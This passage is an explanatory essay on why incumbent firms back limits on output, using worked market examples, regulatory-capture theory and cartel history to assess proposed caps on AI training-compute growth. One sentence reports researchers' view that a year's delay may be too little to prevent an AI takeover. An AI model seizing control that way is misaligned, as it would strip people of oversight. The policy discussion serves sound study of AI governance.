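# When established firms back limits on output, and what this suggests about a cap on AI compute growth

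## Output limits and caps on compute growth

An output restriction is any rule or agreement that holds an industry's production, capacity or number of suppliers below what competition would give, such as a state regulator's limit on how much each oil well may pump. Firms normally want to grow and often fight such rules, but oil producers, airlines, taxi owners and chemical makers have all at some time asked for limits on their own industries, accepted them, or defended them once they existed.

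Some AI developers now talk in a similar way. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back. A slowdown could take the form of a compute growth cap, a rule limiting how much the training compute of the largest AI models may rise each year. Whether a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far) would gain or lose under such a cap depends on details that older industries have fought over.

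An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when someone proposes a limit, such as a cab owner who is working before the city stops issuing licences. A quota is the share of the permitted total that one firm, country or licence holder may supply, such as the barrels a day that OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, allots to one member. Regulators usually work out quotas from a baseline, a past quantity that they also use to calculate permitted growth. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, used 1986 as the baseline year for CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy ozone. The choice of baseline is worth money, so each firm will want a year when its output was high, such as a recent year if it has just doubled production. Grandfathering means giving quotas or licences free to existing firms according to their past activity, as when a city gives every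 owner a licence for each cab already running.

### Four kinds of limit

Some limits fall on the quantity sold. Japan's restraint on car exports to the United States, which began in 1981, held down the number of cars shipped. Others fall on capacity, meaning what firms can produce or carry. In 1971, three US airlines agreed, with their regulator's approval, to fly fewer seats on certain routes. A limit can also fall on the number of suppliers. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi medallions limits how many cabs there are, but not how many passengers each one carries. A rule can also limit the rate of growth without setting a final size. At intervals between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, a scheme that bankers nicknamed the corset.

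A compute growth cap takes the same form as the corset, but what it limits is closer to what the airlines' agreement limited, because developers use training compute to make their product and do not sell it. They sell the use of finished models. Running those models for customers, called inference, also takes compute, but a cap on training does not restrict it. A developer under the cap could therefore keep adding customers as fast as its chips allowed, but could not train its next model with vastly more compute than its last. This limits how far lessons from oil or cars carry over, since a limit on barrels makes oil itself scarce, while a cap on training makes better models scarce only to the extent that they need more compute.

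### Why compute is the thing to limit

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

Capable models depend on data and algorithms as well as compute, but compute is the easiest of the three for an outsider to count. A quota needs a countable unit, such as barrels or cars, and capability has no obvious unit of this kind. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a proposal for stopping the development of superintelligence, argues that people can copy software at almost no cost, change it instantly and send it across any border, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Checking a limit on compute would therefore need the cooperation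 of only a handful of large companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that verification could work partly because compute is measurable and concentrated in a few companies.

The weakness of a compute cap is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The cap becomes less effective if researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past algorithmic innovations and examined what fraction of them needed less compute than a given cap. It concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that even doubling a cap would only slightly change the share of innovations that fell under it. The paper covers only past discoveries and leaves open how much capability developers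 would forgo by not building larger models. Still, it suggests that a cap on compute growth would slow progress from larger models and leave progress from better algorithms largely unaffected.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year proposal

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nardo (2023) proposed an unusually precise growth cap in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. Under it, humanity would hold the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. Nardo took the number from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and modelled the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, a single figure that people can support even if they favour different policies for different reasons. The proposal is therefore only a target, with no enforcement mechanism, and Nardo deliberately offered no particular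 justification for the figure.

If compute grows by *g* OOMs a year, it multiplies by 10^*g* each year and by 10^(*gt*) over *t* years. With *g* = 0.2, it multiplies by about 1.58 each year and by about 4 over three years. Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOMs a year. At that rate, compute multiplies by 125 over three years.

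| Years from the start | At 0.2 OOMs a year | At 5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,125 |

Three years of growth at the trend rate would take ten and a half years under the cap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend is 4 to 6 times a year, so compute could grow by a factor of 64 to 216 in three years. Even a factor of 64 is sixteen times what the cap would permit in that time.

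Growth in training compute may also slow without any rule. Part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has risen about 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth would then drop to about 3.6 times a year, or 46 times over three years, unless developers compensated, which they might well do by using more chips.

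A cap of 0.2 OOM a year, or 58% growth, is stricter than it sounds because chips also keep improving. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that pace continued and chips made up most of the cost, a developer whose largest training run grew by 58% a year would need to raise its spending on that run by only about 6% a year, whereas training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The cap would therefore nearly freeze the budget for the largest run, and its effect on profits would depend partly on what developers did with the savings.

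*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also fixes a baseline: 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. The limit for any later year *Y* is

log₁₀(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022),

which gives 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP for 2026 and 10²⁵ for 2027. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8×10²⁵, had already overshot the line when Nardo wrote, and would have had to wait until March 2029. By the same formula a run the size of Grok 4's would have to wait until the middle of 2035. Nardo chose a past date on purpose. If the baseline were simply the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall, since every month of delay would raise the starting point. The drawback is plain enough: a 2022 baseline now puts the leading developers far over the limit before the rule begins, and it is hard to see them agreeing to that.

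Nardo prefers to measure an "effective training footprint" rather than raw compute. The footprint includes the compute of any earlier model that a new one builds on, and multiplies the total by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, the footprint of a model trained with it doubles. If efficiency doubled every year, raw compute would have to fall by about a fifth each year to keep the footprint's growth within the cap. The comparison of 4 with 125 instead treats the cap as a limit on raw operations, the unit Epoch AI uses to measure the trend.

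Nardo's line is the same for every developer, but a regulator could instead let each developer grow by 58% a year from its own baseline, which would be a form of grandfathering. If the leader's largest run used 5×10²⁶ FLOP and a rival's used 10²⁶, then after three years under individual baselines the leader could use 2×10²⁷ and the rival 4×10²⁶, so the leader's limit would still be five times the rival's. Under a common line that starts at the leader's level, the rival could also use 2×10²⁷ if it could pay for it. Both designs have the same growth rate, but individual baselines protect the leader's position and a common line does not.

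### Fixed ceilings and caps on research share

A fixed ceiling is an amount of compute that no training run may exceed. *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model output and a second limit on how fast a model runs, and it allows both to be adjusted. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international regime in which states prohibit training above a set threshold, track chip production, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective.

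A ceiling and a growth cap constrain developers at different times. A ceiling of 10²⁷ is one doubling above Grok 4's level. At the trend rate, a developer would reach it in about five months without being slowed, and then have to stop. Under a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year, the same doubling would take eighteen months, but growth could continue afterwards. A ceiling also lets every follower catch up eventually, because the leader can't go beyond it.

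Another design limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than the size of its training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on 18 November for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out such a plan. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it contributes to capabilities research, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They would then keep the capabilities share under a cap, which Larsen and Dean set at 15% in their main estimate. The category is broad, covering experiments on algorithms and data, the training itself, and internal use of AI models to support either. In a hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

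The plan grew out of an August post, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested minimum shares instead, perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for other uses. In the post, "pacing" means moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives, by deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

A cap on research's share of compute still lets research compute grow as the total grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models total compute as doubling every six months. At a constant share, research compute doubles just as fast and grows 64-fold in three years, compared with fourfold under the 0.2 OOM cap. The model assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given capability, but the growth in compute alone still makes research eight times faster.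 Total compute may take longer than six months to double. Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at 2.5 times a year, and at that rate research compute would grow about 16-fold in three years.

A share cap does cut research compute sharply on the first day. Going from 64% to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.3, which a company whose total compute doubles every six months would make up in roughly a year. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is also about a year, for how long a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems. The match may be luck, since the 64% is only an illustration. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put something more durable in place. According to the August post, any constant share also provides most of the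 extra time while systems are still relatively weak, when it is least useful.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

No cap on compute growth appears to be in force anywhere at the start of December 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers that meet them may train models of any size. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but have not yet specified a number.

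The two bills in the US Congress that come closest to a cap on compute growth would impose other kinds of limit. Heffernan (2026) describes both in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece. One is a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres, which would limit capacity. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause all work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The superintelligence bill had received no hearing or vote when Heffernan wrote in November. Democrats won both chambers that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December. Under the superintelligence bill, the new department could update its definition of advanced AI through a "rolling threshold", according to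 The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. If the department barred training above the threshold and raised the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, the result would be a cap on compute growth, though there is no sign that the sponsors intend one.

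## How a limit on output can raise profits

A limit on growth or output need not hurt the firms under it. Competing firms usually sell more than the amount that would maximize their combined profit. Each extra unit lowers the price for all of them, but the firm that sells it considers only the loss on its own sales. A limit that binds every firm removes the excess. A small invented market shows how large the gain in profit can be and which firms receive it.

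### Three equal firms

Suppose three firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, taking the other two firms' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If the other two sell *R* units between them, a firm that sells *q* units earns

*q* × (100 − *R* − *q* − 10),

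which is highest when *q* = (90 − *R*)/2. All three can satisfy this at once only if each makes 22.5 units. They then sell 67.5 units in total at a price of 32.5, and each firm earns 506.25.

Now suppose a regulator holds each firm to 15 units. The total falls to 45, the price rises to 55 and each firm earns 675. A firm has lost its old margin of 22.5 on the 7.5 units it no longer sells, which costs it 168.75. But it makes 22.5 more on each of the 15 units it still sells, which brings in 337.5. A single owner of all three firms would also choose 45 units, so no other total would earn the industry more. (A firm could do better still by exceeding its 15 units while the others kept to theirs, so someone has to enforce the limit.)

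A regulator can raise the firms' profits with any of a wide range of limits. If total output is *Q*, the three firms together earn *Q* × (90 − *Q*), which equals the unrestricted 1,518.75 at both *Q* = 67.5 and *Q* = 22.5. Any total between these two, split equally, leaves each firm at least as well off as under competition. At *Q* = 22.5, each firm sells only 7.5 units, but at a price of 77.5, and still earns 506.25. A limit could therefore remove two-thirds of the industry's output without reducing the firms' profits, so their support for a limit does not show that it is mild.

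Buyers lose more than the firms gain. Economists measure buyers' benefit from a product as the most they would have paid for it minus what they actually pay. When output falls from 67.5 to 45, this benefit falls by about 1,266, while the three firms together gain 506.

These figures depend on how hard the firms competed before the limit. If competition had already pushed the price close to 10, they would have been making almost no profit and would gain much more from a limit. If they had already been holding back, they would gain less.

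### Unequal firms and the baseline

Now suppose one firm still makes a unit for 10, while the other two spend 25. Without a limit, the efficient firm makes 30 units and the others 15 each, the price is 40, and the profits are 900, 225 and 225. A regulator then cuts the total to 45, either by giving each firm an equal quota or by limiting each to 75% of its past output.

| Rule | Efficient firm | Each of the other two | All three together |
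| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 30 units, profit 900 | 15 units, profit 225 | profit 1,350 |
| Equal quotas | 15 units, profit 675 | 15 units, profit 450 | profit 1,575 |
| 75% of past output | 22.5 units, profit 1,012.5 | 11.25 units, profit 337.5 | profit 1,687.5 |

Buyers pay 55 under either rule. The efficient firm loses a quarter of its profit under equal quotas but gains an eighth under quotas set at 75% of past output, so it should oppose the equal quotas and support the proportional ones. The other two firms gain under both rules, but they gain more under equal quotas. The rule for setting the baseline can therefore determine who supports a limit, even when the limit stays the same.

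A limit could benefit all three firms. At a price of 55, the efficient firm earns 45 per unit, so it needs a quota of at least 20 to match its old profit of 900. The other two earn 30 per unit and need at least 7.5 each. These minimum quotas add up to 35 of the 45 units, which leaves 10 to divide. All three firms could want a limit but fail to agree on one because each wants more of those 10 units.

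A regulator can also set equal quotas unintentionally by basing them on past output, and an old baseline hurts whichever firm has improved most since. Suppose all three firms had costs of 25 in the baseline year. Each would have made 18.75 units and earned about 352, and a rule allowing each firm 80% of that output would set every quota at 15 units. If nothing had changed since, every firm's profit would rise to 450. But if one firm has since cut its cost to 10, it now makes 30 units and earns 900, and the same quota lowers its profit to 675.

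### Who receives the quota rent

A quota rent is the extra profit that goes to whoever holds the right to supply a good that a limit has made scarce. With quotas of 15, each of three equal firms makes a profit of 675 instead of 506.25, so its quota rent is 168.75. The firms keep this rent only because the regulator gave them the quotas for free.

A tax could reduce output to the same level. If the government charged 30 on every unit, the firms' costs would rise from 10 to 40 a unit, each would make 15 units, and the price would again be 55. Each firm would then earn only 225, less than half of what it earned before, and the government would collect 1,350. Selling the quotas to the firms at 30 a unit would have the same result. Buyers are equally badly off in all three cases, but the firms have a strong reason to prefer free quotas.

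In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this difference to explain why governments kept imposing direct limits on pollution when most economists preferred to tax it. As Yohe summarises their argument in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, those being regulated prefer direct limits and have the means to press that preference on politicians. Limits on pollution can also keep new firms out, which protects the profits of existing ones. The argument depends on who gets the quotas. Fullerton (2001) mentions grandfathering as one way to issue tradable pollution permits. Grandfathering leaves the rent with existing firms, whereas an auction would transfer much of it to the government.

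Yohe objects that governments may have their own good reasons for choosing limits. Research on regulation under uncertainty had found that economists' general preference for taxes was not fully justified. A regulator that does not know firms' costs cannot tell how far a given tax will reduce output, and if too much output would be dangerous, it may do better to fix the quantity. The existence of a quota is therefore weak evidence that firms asked for it, though the evidence is stronger if they also lobbied to get the quotas free of charge.

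### Why firms ask governments for limits

In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists had mostly assumed that regulation existed to protect the public. Shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms is now called regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

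Stigler's explanation starts with how much each buyer and firm has at stake. If the invented market had 10,000 buyers, the limit would cost each of them about 0.13 on average, while each firm would gain 168.75. Even finding out about the limit would not be worth a buyer's time. The firms know exactly what they want, and there are few enough of them to organise. They can offer political parties the votes and money that parties need.

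An industry with that much influence might ask for a limit instead of cash because cash would attract new firms that take a share of it. Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. On this argument, an industry would prefer cash only if its supply could not expand much anyway.

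Firms with political power will therefore want to control entry, and Stigler proposed that every industry with enough power would try to. He also expected regulators to slow the growth of firms that did get in. Interstate trucking in the United States seemed to fit. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. By the late 1960s regulators were receiving more than 5,000 applications for new licences each year.

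Large firms do not get everything they want from this process. Small firms have more influence over a legislature than over a market, so Stigler expected them to get more generous quotas. When the oil import quotas began in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest 3.8%. A rule based purely on past output would have given both the same percentage. Politics had moved the quotas partway towards equal quotas for every firm, the rule that hurts the efficient firm in the invented market.

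Stigler's own statistics support his theory unevenly. He examined state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucking. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where longer railway journeys made trucks less of a threat, and where roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. He also expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier. All the statistically significant results fit this prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant.

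The main objection is that firms have often fought regulation and lost. Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, makes this point in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. US industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era in the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Peltzman thinks that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), called the economists' capture theory the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in the theory and its evidence. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that Stigler claimed too much.

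Peltzman would keep the part of the theory about what happens after a rule exists. Firms spend years learning to work with existing institutions, and they oppose a new rule because it makes some of that knowledge worthless. Once they have lost, they learn the new rule and help to administer and shape it. If this is right, a firm's first reaction to a limit is a poor guide to its long-run behavior, and a firm that fights a limit today may well defend it ten years later.

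### Why politicians grant only part of what firms ask

If firms got the limit they wanted, as in Stigler's theory, output in the invented market would be capped at 45 units and the price would be 55. Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians will usually choose a looser limit and a lower price, because they also need consumers' support. His theory replaced Stigler's single winner with a compromise between producers and consumers.

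The trade-off gets worse for the politician as the price rises. Raising the price from 32.5 to 37.5 earns the three equal firms an extra 200 and costs buyers 325. Raising it from 50 to 55 earns the firms only 25 more and still costs buyers about 238. Near the most profitable price, a further increase therefore gains the politician little support from firms and still loses support from buyers. A politician who values both groups' support will choose a price above the competitive one and below the one the firms want most. Firms should expect a looser limit than they asked for, or one with conditions. They may still support it, since any total output between 22.5 and 67.5 earns them at least as much as competition would.

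This theory is hard to refute unless a researcher measures political influence separately. Nobody can directly observe how much weight a politician gives each group, and almost any price between the two extremes fits some set of weights. The theory also explains little about when regulation begins or ends, and Peltzman concedes in his essay that economists still lack a good theory of either.

Peltzman illustrates the gap with a plan he worked on in the Nixon administration to bring more competition into freight transport. Truckers and their union lobbied against it, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain did not lobby actively for it. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the planners to drop the idea because the lobbying had frightened his members. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five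 years every item on the 1971 agenda was law. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to Congress being tired of covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. The truckers still wanted the old rules, but politicians had less reason to keep them.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Some firms gain from a rule even if it raises their own costs, provided that it raises their rivals' costs by enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a dominant firm that faces many small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less at any given price and leave more of the market to the dominant firm. The dominant firm profits if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, it is enough that

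*A* / *M* < 1 / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)).

Here *A* is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, *M* is the rise in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit, and *s* is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticities *e* and *f* are the percentage changes in what buyers purchase and what the small firms supply when the price changes by 1%. If the dominant firm has half the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, the right-hand side is one half, so the firm gains from any rule that raises its average cost by less than half as much as it raises the small firms' cost of making one more unit.

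Something similar happens in the three-firm market with unit costs of 10, 25 and 25 if a safety rule adds 2 to the efficient firm's unit cost and 6 to each rival's. The price rises from 40 to 43.5, the efficient firm's profit rises from 900 to about 992, and each rival's profit falls from 225 to about 156. If the rule added 6 to every firm's unit cost, the efficient firm's profit would fall too.

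Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply, perhaps at a loss, to try to drive rivals out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman also find that if entry barriers keep new firms out, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the industry's profits, as long as the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost does and buyers do not cut back much.

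Government rules are an obvious way to do this. Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. According to Lancieri and Zingales's introduction to the same collection, Lancieri and colleagues count Hewlett Packard's push for stricter environmental controls as another case. A rule can also have this effect without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that new drugs are safe and effective far better than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Neither example shows that the large firms asked for the rules.

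Scheffman, one of the theory's inventors, later became its critic. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he and Higgins point out that even in theory such a strategy can raise or lower prices, and can sometimes help its supposed victims. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since a firm that makes a better product harms its rivals too. Scheffman had learned this as a government economist on a case against the large US oil companies. In internal documents, the companies often worried about independent petrol sellers and hinted at ways to squeeze them. But the independents were gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them increasing amounts of petrol. Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had been a significant problem historically, except where firms used the government to do it. An output limit backed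 by law falls within that exception, so their criticism is weaker here than against private tactics.

### When to expect firms to support a limit

The examples and theories suggest five conditions under which a profit-seeking firm should support a limit. Each condition gives a prediction that can be tested against the historical record.

1. The firm's growth is slow or costly. A firm that could not have expanded much anyway gives up little. In the invented market, a firm whose costs are stuck at 25 gains from a quota of 15, while one that has cut its costs to 10 loses from it. Support should therefore come mostly from firms whose growth is slowing or becoming more expensive, and it should fade when a firm finds a cheaper way to expand.

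2. The baseline is favourable. The efficient firm needs at least 20 of the 45 units to be no worse off. If the theory is right, firms should change sides when the baseline year or formula changes, even if the overall limit does not. They should also put a lot of effort into arguing about past figures.

3. New firms cannot enter. Suppose that three equal firms keep to 15 units each and a fourth, also with costs of 10, comes in without a quota. Its best choice is 22.5 units, which pushes the total back up to 67.5 and the price back down to 32.5. The original firms then earn 337.5 each, well below the 506.25 they earned with no limit and no fourth firm. The limit can itself cause the problem. A newcomer that had to earn 400 to recover its start-up costs would stay out of the unrestricted market, where it would make 324, but would enter the restricted one and make about 506. Firms should therefore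 ask for barriers to entry along with the limit, and support it less if they do not get them.

4. The limit binds rivals. If only two of the three equal firms have to keep to 15 units, the third will make 30 and earn 900. The two that obey will earn 450 each, less than they would without any limit. Firms should thus oppose a rule that exempts a strong competitor, perhaps because it operates abroad, and should press for inspections and penalties that reach it.

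5. Buyers have few close substitutes. Stigler noted that bus companies would gain little from regulation because passengers could share cars instead. Suppose that buyers in the invented market can get something just as good for 40. The firms then cannot charge 55, and with quotas of 15 they earn only 450 each. A looser limit of 20 units each would still pay, because it would bring the price to exactly 40 and each firm's profit to 600. Close substitutes should therefore make firms favour looser limits, or none, and should also give them a reason to seek restrictions on the substitutes.

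A firm may meet all five conditions and still support a limit mainly because it believes the product is dangerous, and firms with money at stake often campaign alongside people who have moral reasons. Either motive would lead the firm to support the limit, so its support alone doesn't show which one matters more. The motives are easier to distinguish when a firm supports a limit that would lose it money, which suggests conviction, or when it stops supporting a limit after a change that affects its profits but not the danger, which suggests profit.

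## How cartels divide output and catch cheats

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit output, fix prices or divide markets. A member can want a limit for the whole industry and still want to exceed its own share. Courts in most countries will not enforce a cartel's quotas and may punish its members for setting them, so the cartel usually has to deal with this temptation itself.

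If we now treat profits in the invented market as yearly, each of the three equal firms earns 675 a year when all keep to their quotas of 15 units. A firm that cheats by making 30 units while the other two keep to their quotas earns 900.

### When restraint pays

Suppose the loyal firms discover the cheating after a year and abandon the agreement for good. All three then go back to earning 506.25 each, as they did without an agreement. The cheat has gained 225 in the first year and loses 168.75 in every later year, so its choice depends on how much it cares about later years. Let *d* be the value today of a profit of 1 next year. If *d* is 0.9, the firm treats 100 next year as worth 90 now, and 100 the year after as worth 81. Over all later years, the loss from cheating is worth

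168.75 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = 168.75 × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Restraint pays if this comes to at least 225. That requires *d*/(1 − *d*) to be at least 4/3, so *d* must be at least 4/7, or about 0.571.

Most firms would easily meet this threshold. A firm that wants a 10% return has a *d* of about 0.91. But the example assumes that cheating is detected within a year, that the market stays the same and that the firms are equal.

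If detection takes *T* years instead of one, the cheat collects its extra 225 in each of those years, and the losses start later. Restraint then pays only if *d* to the power *T* is at least 4/7.

| Time before the others find out | Lowest *d* at which restraint pays |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.11 |
| 1 year | 0.57 |
| 2 years | 0.76 |
| 4 years | 0.87 |

A firm with a *d* of 0.8 would therefore keep to an agreement if cheats were caught within two years, but not if catching them took three.

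Rapid change also makes quotas harder to sustain, because a firm gains nothing from restraint if the agreement becomes worthless. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that a new product will make the quotas irrelevant. A firm with a *d* of 0.9 should multiply it by the 60% chance that the agreement still matters next year, which gives 0.54, too low to deter it from cheating. Steady market growth makes cheating less attractive, because it increases the later profits that a cheat gives up.

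Unequal firms can be even harder to hold together. In the earlier example, one firm has unit costs of 10 and the others 25. Under equal quotas of 15, the efficient firm earns less than it would without an agreement, so no value of *d* will keep it in. If it gets 21 units and its rivals 12 each, it earns 945, only 45 more than under open competition, but it could earn 1,089 by cheating for a year. It will comply only if its *d* is at least 0.76, while its rivals need only 0.38. Raising its quota to 22.5 units, three-quarters of its past output, would lower its minimum *d* to 0.53. A cartel of unequal firms can therefore survive, but the quotas have to give the firm that can most easily expand enough profit to deter it from cheating.

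### Secret price cuts

All of this assumes that the loyal firms can tell when someone has cheated. But a firm can cheat secretly by keeping its official price and offering some customers a private discount. Stigler (1964) assumed that firms in a concentrated industry want to collude, and tried to explain why many can't. He described policing an agreement as a problem in the theory of information. A firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' private deals, so it has to infer cheating from lost customers, even though customers also leave by chance.

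Carlton and Peltzman, in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compare detecting a cheat in a cartel to detecting one in a friendly dice game. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20. This could easily be bad luck, since a fair game would produce at least 20 losses about one time in twelve. It would produce at least 40 losses in 100 rounds about one time in fifty, and at least 400 in 1,000 practically never. The rate of loss is the same in each case, but the player needs many rounds to be confident that the die is unfair. A cartel member also needs many observations to be confident that another member is cheating, and the cheat keeps profiting during the months it takes to gather them.

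Cheating is harder to prevent in a cartel with more members. Suppose 600 buyers choose at random among six sellers who charge the same price. Each seller expects 100 customers, but the actual number will often differ by nine or so by chance. If one seller attracts 20 extra customers with secret discounts, its five rivals lose only four each, too few for any of them to notice, whereas a single rival would have lost all 20. The cheat's total of 120 is more conspicuous, so sellers who share their sales figures can catch it sooner than sellers who see only their own. Firms are also more tempted to cheat when there are many of them. With ten equal firms in the invented market instead of three, the lowest *d* at which restraint pays would be 0.75, even if detection still took only a year.

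Firms can also mistake weak demand for cheating. Green and Porter, in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), modelled firms that cannot see each other's output and respond to a low market price by abandoning their output limits for a while. No firm in the model cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. If the firms ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished. A price war is therefore poor evidence that anyone broke the agreement.

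### The Sugar Institute

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, tried to solve the information problem directly. Genesove and Mullin studied it in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), using detailed notes on its weekly meetings. Economists generally have to infer what a cartel did from prices and sales, but these notes record what the refiners discussed and how they handled accusations of cheating.

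Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute's Code of Ethics laid down rules of trade that made price cuts easier to detect. When refiners sell on different terms, one of them can hide a discount in the freight charge or in a special arrangement for a large order, but when they all use the same terms, any discount has to show up in the price. Prices rose once the refiners had standardised their practices, even though they had never agreed on a price and the Institute set no production quotas or market shares.

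At the weekly meetings, members decided how the rules applied to new situations and whether a refiner had cheated. A refiner could also explain a change in advance so the others wouldn't mistake it for cheating. This reduced the risk of a price war starting by accident.

Genesove and Mullin found that some refiners cheated, but that the others retaliated only mildly, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. Simple theories of collusion instead predict that the threat of collapse deters all cheating, so firms never have to carry it out.

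The three-firm example suggests why mild punishment may be enough. If the firms suspend their agreement for one year after a year of cheating, the cheat gains 225 and loses at most 168.75, so the threat doesn't deter it. But if they catch it after three months, it has gained only about 56, and a year's suspension would deter almost any firm. The refiners' weekly meetings made quick detection more likely. A cartel that finds cheats quickly can forgive them, which also spares the loyal members the cost of ending the agreement. The refiners' scheme ended because the federal government sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Institute in 1936.

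### Light bulbs that lasted 1,000 hours

The refiners all sold much the same sugar. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would limit how quickly their products improve, and some cartels have set limits of that kind.

The best known is Phoebus, a cartel of light-bulb makers. In 1924 the world's main manufacturers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, signed the cartel agreement, according to Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014), which summarises research by the historian Markus Krajewski. They divided the world market among themselves and gave each member a sales quota. By 1925 they had also set the life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours.

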